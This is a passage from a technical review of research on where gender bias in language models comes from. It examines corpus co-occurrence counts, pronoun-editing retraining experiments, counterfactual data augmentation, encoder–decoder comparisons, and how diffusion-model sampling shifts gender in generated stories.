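Thaler and colleagues' design could separate learned amplification from amplification caused by sampling settings, because one of their four configurations sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. Any amplification in that configuration must be learned, apart from the effect of discarding mixed texts. But their averages pool all four configurations. The settings could still have a meaningful effect even though configuration and prompt type explained under 3% of the variation. If women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points, mostly because occupations differ, 3% of the variance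 would allow differences between settings with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, compared with an average amplification of 8.5.

The result for the personal care sector hints that some of the amplification was learned. Female words were more common than male words for this sector in Dolma, so a low temperature and the rule about mixed texts should both have raised women's share, but it fell by 5.6 points. However, the sector has only six occupations, including barber, so the average could hide increases in some occupations and decreases in others.

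Clearer evidence of learned amplification comes from speech translation, where researchers have read the probabilities directly. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian, trained only on one public corpus. When a speaker says "I have become a student", the Italian translation needs either *diventato* (masculine) or *diventata* (feminine). For the words tested, the masculine form made up on average 68% to 71% of occurrences in the training text, depending on the language. The researchers then replaced the audio information with zeros, leaving only the part of the network that writes the translation at work. In the Transformer system, this part gave the masculine form 74% to 81% of the two forms' combined probability. No sampling was involved, so the excess must be learned, although running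 a network without its usual input is unnatural.

Models don't always amplify the gender patterns of their training text. Systems with a different type of audio encoder, the Conformer, used the masculine form only 63% to 64% of the time, less than its share of the training text. These systems also translated into one language each, while the Transformer handled several, so the type of encoder may not be the only reason for the difference.

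In the same study, training counts acted as a default that other evidence could easily override. With the audio restored, the Transformer produced 197 feminine forms in Spanish, 173 of which were less common in training than their masculine counterparts. In one Italian example, the masculine *diventato* made up 57% of the occurrences in training and got 85% of the probability without audio, but with a woman's voice the feminine form got 99%. A prompt like "The nurse said that" contains no such evidence, which is probably why counts predict its continuation so well.

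### Sentences chosen to lack gendered associations

If co-occurrence explained everything, a model should show no preference in a sentence whose words all occur equally readily with *she* and *he*. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested this prediction with a method they call UnStereoEval. They counted words within windows of ten words in the Pile, a public training corpus, and gave each word *w* the score

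$$\delta(w)=\text{PMI}(w,\text{she})-\text{PMI}(w,\text{he}).$$

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Researchers picked 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences using them, each in a *she* and a *he* version. They then removed every sentence containing a word whose score was too far from zero in either direction. A typical remaining sentence is "We appreciate that she's here." Six people checked samples and judged 97% of the sentences neutral.

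A model passed a sentence pair if it rated neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The 28 models, released in 2024 or earlier, passed only 9% to 41% of the pairs. Belem and colleagues also applied the filter to WinoBias, where it removed about three quarters of the sentences. Pass rates on WinoBias changed by −5 to +6 percentage points, so removing the sentences with the most gendered words did not make the models neutral.

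This looks like a serious problem for co-occurrence, but the score leaves out part of what a model learns from counts. The frequency of *w* cancels, which gives

$$\delta(w)=\log\frac{c(w,\text{she})}{c(w,\text{he})}-\log\frac{c(\text{she})}{c(\text{he})},$$

where *c* is a count. A word therefore scores zero when it occurs with *she* and *he* in the same ratio as the two pronouns have in the corpus overall. If *he* is twice as common as *she*, a "neutral" word still occurs twice as often near *he*. A model that had learned this perfectly would favour *he* by about two to one and fail on every sentence. Belem and colleagues expected an unbiased model to have no preference, which follows only if the pronouns are about equally common.

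Overall pronoun counts can't be the whole explanation either, because the models sometimes favoured *she* and sometimes *he*. In the sentences of up to five words, the share of pairs in which OLMo 7B favoured *she* was 48 percentage points higher than the share in which it favoured *he*, and for MPT 30B the gap was 58 points. OPT 6.7B and Mixtral favoured *he* by about 51 points each. Pythia 12B and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile, and its overall ratio of *he* to *she* can't by itself explain why they favoured *she* in these sentences but *he* in the filtered WinoBias sentences.

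Weak associations might account for some of this. The filter checks each word separately, so a sentence can pass even if several of its words are weakly associated with the same gender. Five words with a score of 0.3 each would multiply the odds of *she* by about 4.5, if the scores use natural logarithms and the words act independently. Phrases can also have associations that their individual words lack. Belem and colleagues used clustering to look for hidden patterns and found no obvious ones, and they suggest that the preferences may not be a simple effect of pretraining data. Their experiment is good evidence that single-word associations don't explain every preference, but richer patterns in the same text might.

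### Gendered concepts in the background

Another hard case is a prompt containing a gendered concept that has nothing to do with the person described. In semantic leakage, an irrelevant word in a prompt influences what a model writes. Given a prompt in which a man likes yellow, for example, a model may write that he is a school bus driver. One explanation is that the model uses the detail to build a profile of him. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by attaching the irrelevant detail to someone else, for instance by saying that Henry likes koalas and then asking for Michael's favourite food. The detail still influenced the answers of all nine models, and four of them leaked more than when the prompt was about one person.

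The gender test used 124 concepts stereotypically associated with one gender, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. In the direct condition, the person engaged with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the concept was only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). Each prompt had a control with a generic phrase, such as "Someone was walking down the street". The models were asked for the person's likely gender. In the indirect condition, female-associated concepts raised the proportion of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the indirect shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as the direct one.

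Asking for a gender may prompt a stereotyped guess, so Chen, West and Gonen also measured the probabilities of *she*, *he* and similar words straight after the first sentence, without any question, in four base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The log-odds moved towards the stereotyped gender by 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, so even a concept in the background nearly doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender. The shift went in the stereotyped direction for 119 of the 124 concepts. It was larger for female-associated concepts, partly because the gender-neutral concepts used as controls also moved the models slightly towards *she*.

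These results fit well with the idea that models learn mainly from which words occur near each other. A count of words near *cosmetics store* doesn't record whether the woman in the sentence shopped there or walked past, so a model that had learned mainly from such counts would respond similarly to both. The results are hard to explain if models learn facts about who does what and apply them to the person in question.

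The shift may still be an accurate prediction. Writers choose their details, so a story that mentions a cosmetics store may be more likely to be about a woman, even if she only walks past it. Some of the indirect prompts also contain real evidence about gender. In one, the person saw an online ad for the store, and advertisers target their ads. Telling whether the model's inference is justified or exaggerated would require counts of how often such sentences in the training text continue with *she*, which the study doesn't include. The study does show that a model can introduce gender into a text based on its setting, an effect that tests would miss if they varied only what a person does.

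UnStereoEval and the leakage experiments concern different parts of a model's behaviour. Co-occurrence predicts how a model's preference changes when a prompt mentions a cosmetics store instead of a hardware store, or a nurse instead of a plumber, but it predicts the model's overall preference for *she* or *he* less accurately. Similarly, the Dolma comparison found a strong correlation across occupations, but a lower overall share of women in the outputs than in the corpus.

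### When one corpus stands in for another

When a model's training text is secret, researchers often count words in a public corpus as an approximation. Chen, West and Gonen checked the gender labels of their concepts against GloVe, a set of word vectors derived from co-occurrence in other text, and all 124 labels agreed. Using other text is reasonable for a question as coarse as whether a hardware store is associated more with men, since any large English corpus would probably give the same answer.

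It is much riskier for measuring amplification. The difference between a model and a stand-in corpus has two parts:

$$\text{model}-\text{stand-in}=(\text{model}-\text{own corpus})+(\text{own corpus}-\text{stand-in}).$$

When a model's outputs are compared with a stand-in corpus instead of its actual training text, the measured difference combines amplification, meaning how far the model exaggerates the patterns in its training text, with any difference between the two corpora. If the training text pairs an occupation with *he* 70% of the time and the model does the same, a stand-in with 60% makes the model appear to have added 10 points. A gap of that size between two corpora would not be surprising, because such proportions vary with the mix of sources and the period of the text.

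Belem and colleagues applied counts from the Pile to models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, whose training data is not public. They argued that the Pile is large and varied enough to approximate other training sets. They expected the models trained on it to come closest to neutral, but these models did not. On the unfiltered set of five-word sentences, the Pythia and GPT-J models, which were trained on the Pile, passed on 12% to 40% of pairs, and the models from the Llama 2, MPT, OLMo and Mistral families passed on 9% to 37%. Differences between the Pile and the other training sets are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low pass rates, though they could still affect the results for particular words.

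*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports that the associations of ClinicalBERT, an encoder for medical text, contradicted its clinical corpus in 65.6% of cases, and concludes that the model itself generated most of the bias. But ClinicalBERT started from the weights of an earlier model trained on general text, so some of those associations may come from documents outside the clinical corpus. The paper's breakdowns concern race more than gender.

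## Experiments that change the training text and retrain the model

A retraining experiment trains the same network twice, with the same tokenizer and the same documents in the same order, but changes one property of the text in one run. If the two models differ by more than chance variation, the change caused the difference. Corpus counts can't show what a model would have done if its training text had been different. Comparing two models trained on different corpora doesn't settle this either. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) points out that two corpora differ in many ways that nobody can control for.

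To do this, researchers need the training documents in their original order, checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training) and the saved state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. Most companies release none of these. Training a large model from scratch twice is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually restart from a checkpoint and repeat a short stretch of training.

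### The procedure in *Rewriting History*

Nadkarni and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general three-stage procedure, which they applied in their gender study on OLMo 2 as follows.

1. **Select test items.** The test items were 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences, one with a masculine pronoun and one with a feminine pronoun. For each sentence, the model's answer was the profession to which it gave the higher probability. The researchers kept only the pairs that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one.
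2. **Match documents.** They searched the next stretch of training text for documents that mention the professions in those pairs.
3. **Edit and retrain.** In the matching documents they changed every pronoun of the stereotyped gender to the other gender. A grammar parser settled ambiguous cases, such as whether *his* should become *her* or *hers*. They then resumed training from the checkpoint just before that stretch, with the original optimizer state and learning rates.

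Separate experiments covered male- and female-stereotyped professions, and each was repeated three times. The edited training text spanned steps 5,500 to 6,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model and steps 2,000 to 2,150 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Professions | Model | Sentence pairs selected | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped | 1B | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
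| Male-stereotyped | 7B | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Female-stereotyped | 1B | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Female-stereotyped | 7B | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

All four edits narrowed the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, even though none changed more than 0.7% of the tokens. The 1B model started with more bias and showed a larger reduction. The results for the 7B model are less precise because, with only 18 pairs, one changed answer moves the gap by more than five points.

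Comparing the original model with the retrained one on the selected pairs is misleading because of how the researchers chose those pairs. They kept only pairs where the original model got the stereotyped sentence right and the other sentence wrong, so its accuracy gap was 100 points by construction. Some pairs were selected partly by luck, because results vary between identical training runs. Suppose 100 pairs show the bias in 90% of runs and another 100 show it in 30%. Selection based on the first run would keep 90 pairs from the first group and 30 from the second. In a second run on the same text, 81 + 9 = 90 of those 120 pairs would show the bias again, so the rate would drop from 100% to 75% without any edit.

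Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments on factual knowledge suggest that this effect is large in practice. For these, they selected multiple-choice questions that a checkpoint had answered correctly. When they repeated the training on the unedited text, accuracy on those questions was only 78% to 90%. The fair comparison is therefore with a repeated run on unedited text:

$$\text{effect of the edit}=\text{gap}_{\text{edited run}}-\text{gap}_{\text{repeated unedited run}}.$$

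They used this comparison and averaged over the runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of chance variation, but the gap shrank in both models and for both groups of professions, which would be unlikely by chance.

### Swapping pronouns at the end of pretraining

Biderman and colleagues had edited far more text two years earlier. They trained their Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. For four sizes (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B), they went back to a checkpoint and repeated the last 21 billion tokens (7% of training) with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also tried this with the last 63 billion tokens (21%). They changed the pronouns whether or not a document mentioned a profession.

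Biderman and colleagues tested the models with a version of WinoBias in which the model chooses a pronoun. After a sentence about a mover and a librarian, for example, the model chooses whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers, and 50% counts as no bias. Every edit lowered this score. During retraining, the 6.9B model went from preferring stereotyped answers to preferring anti-stereotyped ones. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, and performance on a general test of language ability got only slightly worse.

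Because this test asks for a pronoun, a general shift towards *her* can look like a loss of stereotypes. If half of the questions concern male-stereotyped jobs and half concern female-stereotyped ones, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{s_F-s_M}{2},$$

where $s_F$ and $s_M$ are the proportions of *her* answers for the female- and male-stereotyped jobs. A model that answers *her* for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second scores 80%. A model that always answers *her* scores exactly 50%, even if it still considers *her* much more likely for librarians than for movers. The OLMo 2 test is less vulnerable to this problem. Its sentences already contain the pronoun, so a general rise in the probability of *she* gives neither profession an advantage.

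The score below 50% at 6.9B means that the model answered *her* more often for movers than for librarians. A uniform shift can't explain this reversal, and the edited text doesn't contain a reversed stereotype, since it calls both of them *she*. One possible explanation is that training adjusts a model most where the actual word was least expected. The edit would then have changed the model's pronoun for movers more than for librarians, possibly by enough to reverse the stereotype. Chance could also have contributed, because Biderman and colleagues describe only one retrained model for each size and window. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence than the drop in scores across all four sizes.

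The late timing of the edit also limits what the result shows. The retrained models used a deduplicated corpus of about 207 billion tokens, so the last 93 billion tokens of training were a second pass through it. Both windows fall within that second pass, so the models had already trained on the same documents with their original pronouns. The most recent text may influence a model disproportionately, although the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was close to its lowest by then. The experiment shows that late changes to the text can alter a trained preference, but a model trained on the edited pronouns from the start might behave differently.

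### Counterfactual data augmentation

Both experiments changed pronouns in one direction only. A related method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds gender-swapped text to the original corpus. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version by Lu and colleagues (2018). A program copies the corpus and swaps the words in 124 gendered pairs throughout the copy. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen", and the model trains on both sentences.

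A word-for-word swap can also introduce serious errors. *Her* corresponds to both *his* and *him*, so a program with a single fixed replacement turns "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of his". To get "his teacher was proud of him", the program has to work out the grammatical role of each *her*. Swapping gendered words but not names would also turn a passage about a queen called Elizabeth into one about a king called Elizabeth.

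Lu and colleagues' improved version did not swap words that referred to a named person, but this exception can strengthen a stereotype. If a passage describes Tom as a powerful executive and refers to him as *he*, the copy does too, so the corpus contains that association twice. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped the names. They paired the 2,500 most frequent male names in US records with the 2,500 most frequent female names, matching them by frequency and by how strongly they indicated a gender. They proposed giving each document a one-half chance of being replaced by its swapped copy, which keeps the corpus the same size and avoids near-duplicates.

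These edits produce very different corpora. Suppose an occupation appears with *he* 70 times and with *she* 30 times, and the program edits all of these passages.

| Edit | *He* afterwards | *She* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change *he* to *she*, as in Pythia and for OLMo 2's male-stereotyped professions | 0 | 100 |
| Swap both pronouns in place | 30 | 70 |
| Add a swapped copy (augmentation) | 100 | 100 |
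| Swap a random half of the documents (substitution) | about 50 | about 50 |

Only the last two edits give a balanced corpus. The one-way edits replace one imbalance with a more extreme one in the opposite direction. This makes them good for testing whether pronouns in the text affect the model, because a large change is easier to detect, but a poor guide to how a model trained on balanced text would behave.

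A swapped sentence can be grammatical but unlike anything people normally write, and training on many such sentences can make a model worse at ordinary language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rephrase each swapped sentence with more context. They then sampled several rephrasings of each result, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how uncertain the smaller target model was between the meanings. They discarded the 30% of results with the highest uncertainty and fine-tuned the target model on the rest.

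The context-aware version improved on ordinary augmentation mainly by preserving language ability. StereoSet measures this by how often a model rates a meaningful continuation as more likely than a meaningless one. Ordinary augmentation cut BERT's score from 79.9 to 68.4, while the context-aware version kept it at 78.7. The two methods differed less on StereoSet's stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal. BERT's fell from about 60 to 58.6 with ordinary augmentation and 57.8 with the context-aware version. GPT-2's fell from 63.2 to 57.3 with ordinary augmentation and 56.1 with the context-aware version.

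This makes the newer method a better remedy but less useful for finding causes. Llama 3's rephrasings introduce a new style and possibly new gender associations, so the edit changes more than one property of the text. Parihar and colleagues also edited only the fine-tuning text, and fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned its associations in pretraining.

### Small models trained from scratch

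If a model is small enough, researchers can train it on edited text from the first step. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained encoders similar to BERT on a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters by the age of 13. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with over 500 for BERT. Male terms made up 2.07% of the corpus and female terms 1.03%. The researchers tracked bias in general by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and they recommend more specialised tests for tracing any particular type.

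In their first experiment, they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Any change in the model could have come from repeating sentences rather than from balancing gender, so they also trained a control model on a corpus in which they had duplicated the same number of random sentences. Both models trained for as many steps as the baseline model, which used the unedited corpus, so they made fewer passes through their larger corpora.

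Both models lost some language performance during training. Augmentation clearly reduced bias and stopped the baseline's steady rise, while the control reduced bias only slightly. Four augmented runs with different random seeds gave similar curves. These results are good evidence that the added counterparts themselves mattered. A stricter control would have duplicated the gendered sentences without swapping them, because the random duplicates increased the model's exposure to gendered sentences less than augmentation did.

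Trhlik and colleagues then tested whether toxic text contributes to bias. Software labelled 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced bias substantially and hurt performance slightly. Deleting the same number of other sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. These other sentences weren't matched by subject, so some of the effect of deleting toxic sentences could come from removing sentences about particular groups, regardless of tone. When a large Llama 3 model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

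A third edit used a model trained to rewrite short passages with a different, randomly chosen gender or race. It changed the gender in 79% of the passages, making the person nonbinary in 27.9%, a woman in 26.8% and a man in 24.2%. This reduced bias more than augmentation did, and performance improved slightly. Because the edit also varied race and wording, its advantage can't be attributed to gender balance alone.

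Whether these results apply to larger models depends on how similar the small ones are to them. Trhlik and colleagues applied several debiasing methods to BERT and to their small model, then compared the changes in bias and performance and found a canonical correlation of 0.98. This statistic finds the weighted combinations of the two measures that agree best across the models, so it can be high by chance when there are few data points, and this comparison had only about eight method variants. Even so, 0.98 is a close match. However, the comparison covered methods applied after pretraining, and BERT is a small encoder from 2018. The researchers recommend confirming promising results on larger models and note that encoders cannot stand in for decoders such as today's chat models.

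### What the edits can establish

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the training text helps cause gendered output. Pronoun edits reduced measured bias in decoders from two model families, both early and late in training, and the BabyLM experiments had the same result with an encoder trained from scratch. Where the researchers repeated runs or added controls, the effect was larger than the controls could explain.

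It is less clear which feature of the text was responsible. Nadkarni and colleagues' matching requires only that a profession appear somewhere in the document, not that any pronoun refer to it. A long article might name a mechanic once and then call a politician *he* fifty times, and the edit would change all fifty. The model may have learned from pronouns that referred to the mechanic, or from the overall mix of gendered pronouns in texts that mention mechanics. The second explanation is plausible, since a cosmetics store in the background of a scene is enough to shift a model's pronouns. Changing only pronouns also creates unusual text, such as an article that calls a man named John *she*.

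The OLMo 2 experiments probably underestimate what the same edit would do throughout training, because the models had learned from unedited text until the short edited window began. At the end of the experiments, that window accounted for about 8% of the smaller model's training steps so far and 7% of the larger one's. The experiments also can't show whether the effect would last, because the text in the rest of pretraining would have had the original pronouns.

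Pronouns near a profession may not be the only cause either. Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments on facts show that removing only the most obvious text can leave much of the effect in place. When they removed every document in the latest stretch of training text that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as *Paris* and *France*, the models were less likely to learn it, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that baseline only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either half, up to 44% of the documents.

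Gender associations can also persist after gendered pronouns are removed from the whole corpus. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (2024), Bartl and Leavy trained Word2Vec, an older system that learns only word vectors, on two versions of a corpus of about 250 million tokens. In one version, a program had replaced *he* and *she* with *they* and 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as *fireman* with *firefighter*. A measure of how strongly male and female names were associated with career and family fell only from 1.28 to 1.06. A classifier could still separate the words that the original system had associated with men from those it had associated with women, with 96% accuracy instead of 98%. First names and other gendered words remained in the text and probably preserved most of the associations.

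Some of the bias that remains after the training text is edited comes from text that the edit didn't reach, and no retraining experiment so far has removed every trace of gender from a large model's corpus. The remaining bias therefore doesn't measure how much the network's design or the tokenizer contributes. Measuring the design's contribution requires changing the network while keeping the text the same.

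## Network type and training objective

People use the word *architecture* for several properties of a model that can vary independently. One is the kind of network, such as a table of word counts, a transformer or a recurrent network. Another is the direction of context, meaning whether the network uses only the words before a position or the words on both sides of it. A third is the training objective, although this is strictly part of the training. Changing any of these could change how a model writes about women and men, even if the training text stays the same.

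The kind of network limits which words can affect a pronoun. Unlike an n-gram model, a transformer can attend to *nurse* directly from anywhere in its context window. State space models, a modern type of recurrent network, read one token at a time and keep a fixed-size summary of everything so far, called the state. In Mamba, the best-known of them, as Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) explain in *MambaLRP*, each token updates the state *h* and produces an output *y*:

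$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token. The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from that token, so it can retain some words and let others fade. If a story mentions a nurse once and needs a pronoun two hundred words later, *nurse* can affect the pronoun only if the state still carries it.

The direction of context matters when evidence about gender comes after the pronoun. If *L* is the text to the left of a gap and *R* the text to its right, then

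$$\frac{p(\text{she}\mid L,R)}{p(\text{he}\mid L,R)}=\frac{p(\text{she}\mid L)}{p(\text{he}\mid L)}\times\frac{p(R\mid L,\text{she})}{p(R\mid L,\text{he})}.$$

If the left context favours *she* over *he* by seven to one, as in GPT-2's nurse example, and the right context is fifty times as likely if the nurse is a man, the combined odds of *she* are 7 × 1/50, or about one to seven. A decoder generating the pronoun uses only the left context, so its odds stay at seven to one.

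The training objective affects how often a model has to guess gender from an occupation during training. Suppose a passage refers to an engineer with two pronouns. A decoder always has to predict the first pronoun from the preceding text, including the occupation. When an encoder trained with 30% of tokens hidden predicts one of the pronouns, the other is visible 70% of the time, so the encoder relies on the occupation less often.

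Direction and training objective would make no difference to a model that had learned its training text perfectly. Multiplying *p*(nurse) by *p*(she | nurse) gives the same result as multiplying *p*(she) by *p*(nurse | she), so perfect models of both types would agree on the proportion of nurses who are women. Differences between real models must come from patterns that a network can't represent or hasn't fully learned, or from the way a program turns probabilities into text.

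### Encoders and decoders trained on the same text

Weller and colleagues ran a small study of gender with their Ettin suite, which has a matched encoder and decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. They recorded whether each model chose a masculine, feminine or neutral pronoun in Winogender sentences, half built on male stereotypes and half on female ones. Encoders filled in a masked pronoun. For decoders, the researchers compared versions of the whole sentence and took the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

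Encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did. Both leaned male, decoders slightly more. Weller and colleagues conclude that the masked-word objective leads a model to choose neutral pronouns over feminine ones. The encoder and decoder in each pair were trained on the same text, so some difference between the two types probably affected the result. But they differed in both training objective and direction of attention, and either could be responsible. Separating the two would require another model, such as one that learns from masked words but reads only the words before them.

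By the formula above, comparing whole sentences amounts to multiplying the two factors on the right, and a perfect model would pick the same pronoun under either scoring method. Small models are far from perfect, though, and the decoder's score includes its errors on every word after the pronoun. Suppose a decoder gives *they* a probability of 45% and *he* 40%, but makes the rest of the sentence 20% likelier after *he* because it has learned little about singular *they*. The relative scores are then 0.45 for *they* and 0.48 for *he*, so the test records *he*. Errors like this could explain some of the decoders' tendency not to choose neutral pronouns.

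The test also counts only the most probable pronoun in each sentence. An encoder that gave *they* 36%, *he* 34% and *she* 30% in every sentence would score as 100% neutral. The difference between encoders and decoders in the chart could therefore be much larger than the difference in their probabilities.

Weller and colleagues also converted finished models from one type to the other by training them on up to 50 billion more tokens with the opposite objective and direction. They tested the converted models on Winogender's original task, which is to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Guessing would score 50%, and models with up to 150 million parameters scored 50% to 58%, so only the results for the two largest sizes are very informative.

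| Model | 400M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder throughout | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| Decoder throughout | 55.3% | 56.7% |
| Decoder converted to encoder | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| Encoder converted to decoder | 54.0% | 55.8% |

The converted decoders could read both sides of the pronoun but still scored 10 to 15 points below the original encoders. Standard errors were under two points, so chance can't explain the gap. The scoring method can't explain it either, assuming the researchers tested both groups in the same way. How a model learned over its whole training seems to matter, not just which words it can read during a test. However, the conversion was short, at about 2.5% of the original training for the 400-million-parameter model, and it used a slightly different version of the masked-word task.

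These results measure accuracy, and a model that is equally accurate with feminine and masculine pronouns can still favor one when it chooses. On the balanced set of sentences, the 400-million-parameter encoder was right 69.2% of the time with each gender, although the encoders leaned male when they had to supply a pronoun themselves. We therefore can't tell from the conversions whether the preference for neutral pronouns comes from the objective or the direction. The male lean in both kinds of model is easier to explain, since they share their training text.

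### Models that fill in words out of order

Encoders are rarely used to write stories, so a preference they show in a gap-filling test may never appear in text that people read. Masked diffusion language models, a newer type, combine an encoder's two-sided attention with the ability to generate text. They learn to restore masked words, and they generate text by starting with a row of masks and filling in a few positions at a time, in any order.

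Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a masked diffusion model and an ordinary decoder on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. Of 1,000 texts from the decoder, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% had an opening five words that no other text shared. Among the diffusion model's texts, 93.4% had a unique five-word opening. The study didn't measure gender, but it shows how different the output can be when the training text is the same. A decoder that has written "Once upon a time, there was a" has to produce *girl* or *boy* almost immediately, while a diffusion model may fill in a pronoun in the middle of the story before it writes the opening. The models weren't perfectly matched, because the diffusion model had 32% more parameters and used different sampling settings.

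The order in which larger diffusion models write words affects gender in their output. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Before each story, while every position was still masked, they measured the probability that the model gave to a female main character. These probabilities already followed occupational stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.80 for LLaDA and 0.76 for Dream with women's share of US jobs in each occupation. Learning from masked words therefore doesn't keep a model from absorbing these stereotypes.

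LLaDA's usual sampling program then strengthened the stereotype. Che and colleagues fitted the log-odds of a woman appearing in the finished stories against the log-odds in the model's initial probabilities. A slope of 1 would mean that the program reproduced those probabilities, but LLaDA's slope was 1.80. With that slope and no overall shift, a job with a 70% initial probability of a man would have men in about 82% of finished stories.

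Part of the increase comes from how the program decides which words to keep. At each step it draws a candidate word for every open position, keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities and discards the rest. If a position draws *she* at 30%, that candidate is more likely to be discarded than *he* would have been at 70%, and the position may then draw *he* at the next step. Che and colleagues estimate that in LLaDA this multiplies the odds of the more likely gender by about 2.3, which would lower the other gender's probability from 40% to 22%.

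In the most striking example, LLaDA initially gave a 66% probability to the manager being female, but only 21% of its stories about managers had a woman as the main character. Favouring the likelier option can't explain this reversal, because it should have raised the 66%. The reversal must come from the words LLaDA wrote before the pronoun.

The order in which a program picks words can change how many of its characters are men, as an invented example shows. Suppose *he* and *she* are equally likely in a story, and the setting is a garage in 80% of stories about men and 40% of stories about women. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, a program that picks the pronoun first still produces 50% men. If it picks the setting first, the chance of a garage rises from 60% to 69%. The chance of *he* rises from 67% to 80% in a garage and falls from 25% to 10% elsewhere, so 58% of the characters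 are men. At temperature 1, both orders give 50%.

Che and colleagues found this kind of shift in LLaDA with prompts where the model's initial probability of a woman was 40–60%. They began some stories by filling in the positions where the model was most confident and others in random order, then finished all of them in random order. The main character was male in 69% of the first group and 49% of the second, although the uncertainty range for the difference is wide (7 to 29 points). Under LLaDA's usual rule, filling in four words per step instead of one raised men's share from 55% to 80%. The slope fell to 1.04 when the program chose the pronoun first, using the model's own probabilities. In Dream, stories shifted towards men whichever order the program used, so order doesn't fully explain the shift there.

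The way a model generates text can therefore change who appears in a story, even when its weights are fixed. In the same study, Qwen2.5, an ordinary decoder, changed much less. Always picking the most likely word instead of sampling raised women's share of its main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But Qwen2.5 and LLaDA were trained on different text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of model type.

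The writing procedure made little difference to how often LLaDA misgendered people who use neopronouns, so the problem is mainly in what the model has learned. When the prompt gave someone's pronoun as *xe*, 95% of the third-person pronouns LLaDA wrote for them were wrong, close to the 96% implied by its initial probabilities. Inserting the right pronoun at the first mention lowered the rate to 58%.

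Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Model Weights* that overall social bias scores for Dream, LLaDA and a later version of LLaDA each changed by more than 40% across 24 sampling settings. The benchmark consists of ambiguous questions about two people, and the score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones. LLaDA scored 0.465 on age but 0.039 on gender identity, or about 19 more stereotyped than counter-stereotyped answers in 486 questions. Gender identity accounts for about 3% of the total imbalance, so the overall score could change greatly without any change in the model's gender bias.

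### Word counts and small transformers

Kabir and colleagues compared network types more broadly, with 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers. They varied the word-sequence length in the n-gram models, and the type of attention and number of layers and attention heads in the transformers. They trained every variant on sentences from the 2018, 2020 and 2024 versions of Wikipedia, with up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences added. Their bias score, which covers all nine kinds of bias in CrowS-Pairs, is the proportion of sentence pairs in which a model gave the more stereotyping sentence the higher probability.

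Neither the number of layers nor the number of heads had a significant correlation with the score. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.28. Each rests on 27 models, and with so few a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The n-gram models seem to show a dramatic one. These are the average scores for models trained on Wikipedia alone:

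| Smoothing method | *n* = 2 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every count | 0.506 | 0.406 | 0.257 |
| Add a constant λ to every count | 0.504 | 0.405 | 0.256 |
| Kneser-Ney | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.488 |

Kabir and colleagues suggest that longer sequences made the models anti-stereotypical or unstable. But the fall is probably an artifact of smoothing, the adjustment that keeps unseen word sequences from getting a probability of zero. With a vocabulary of *V* words, adding one to every count gives a word *w* after a context *c* the probability

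$$p(w\mid c)=\frac{C(c,w)+1}{C(c)+V},$$

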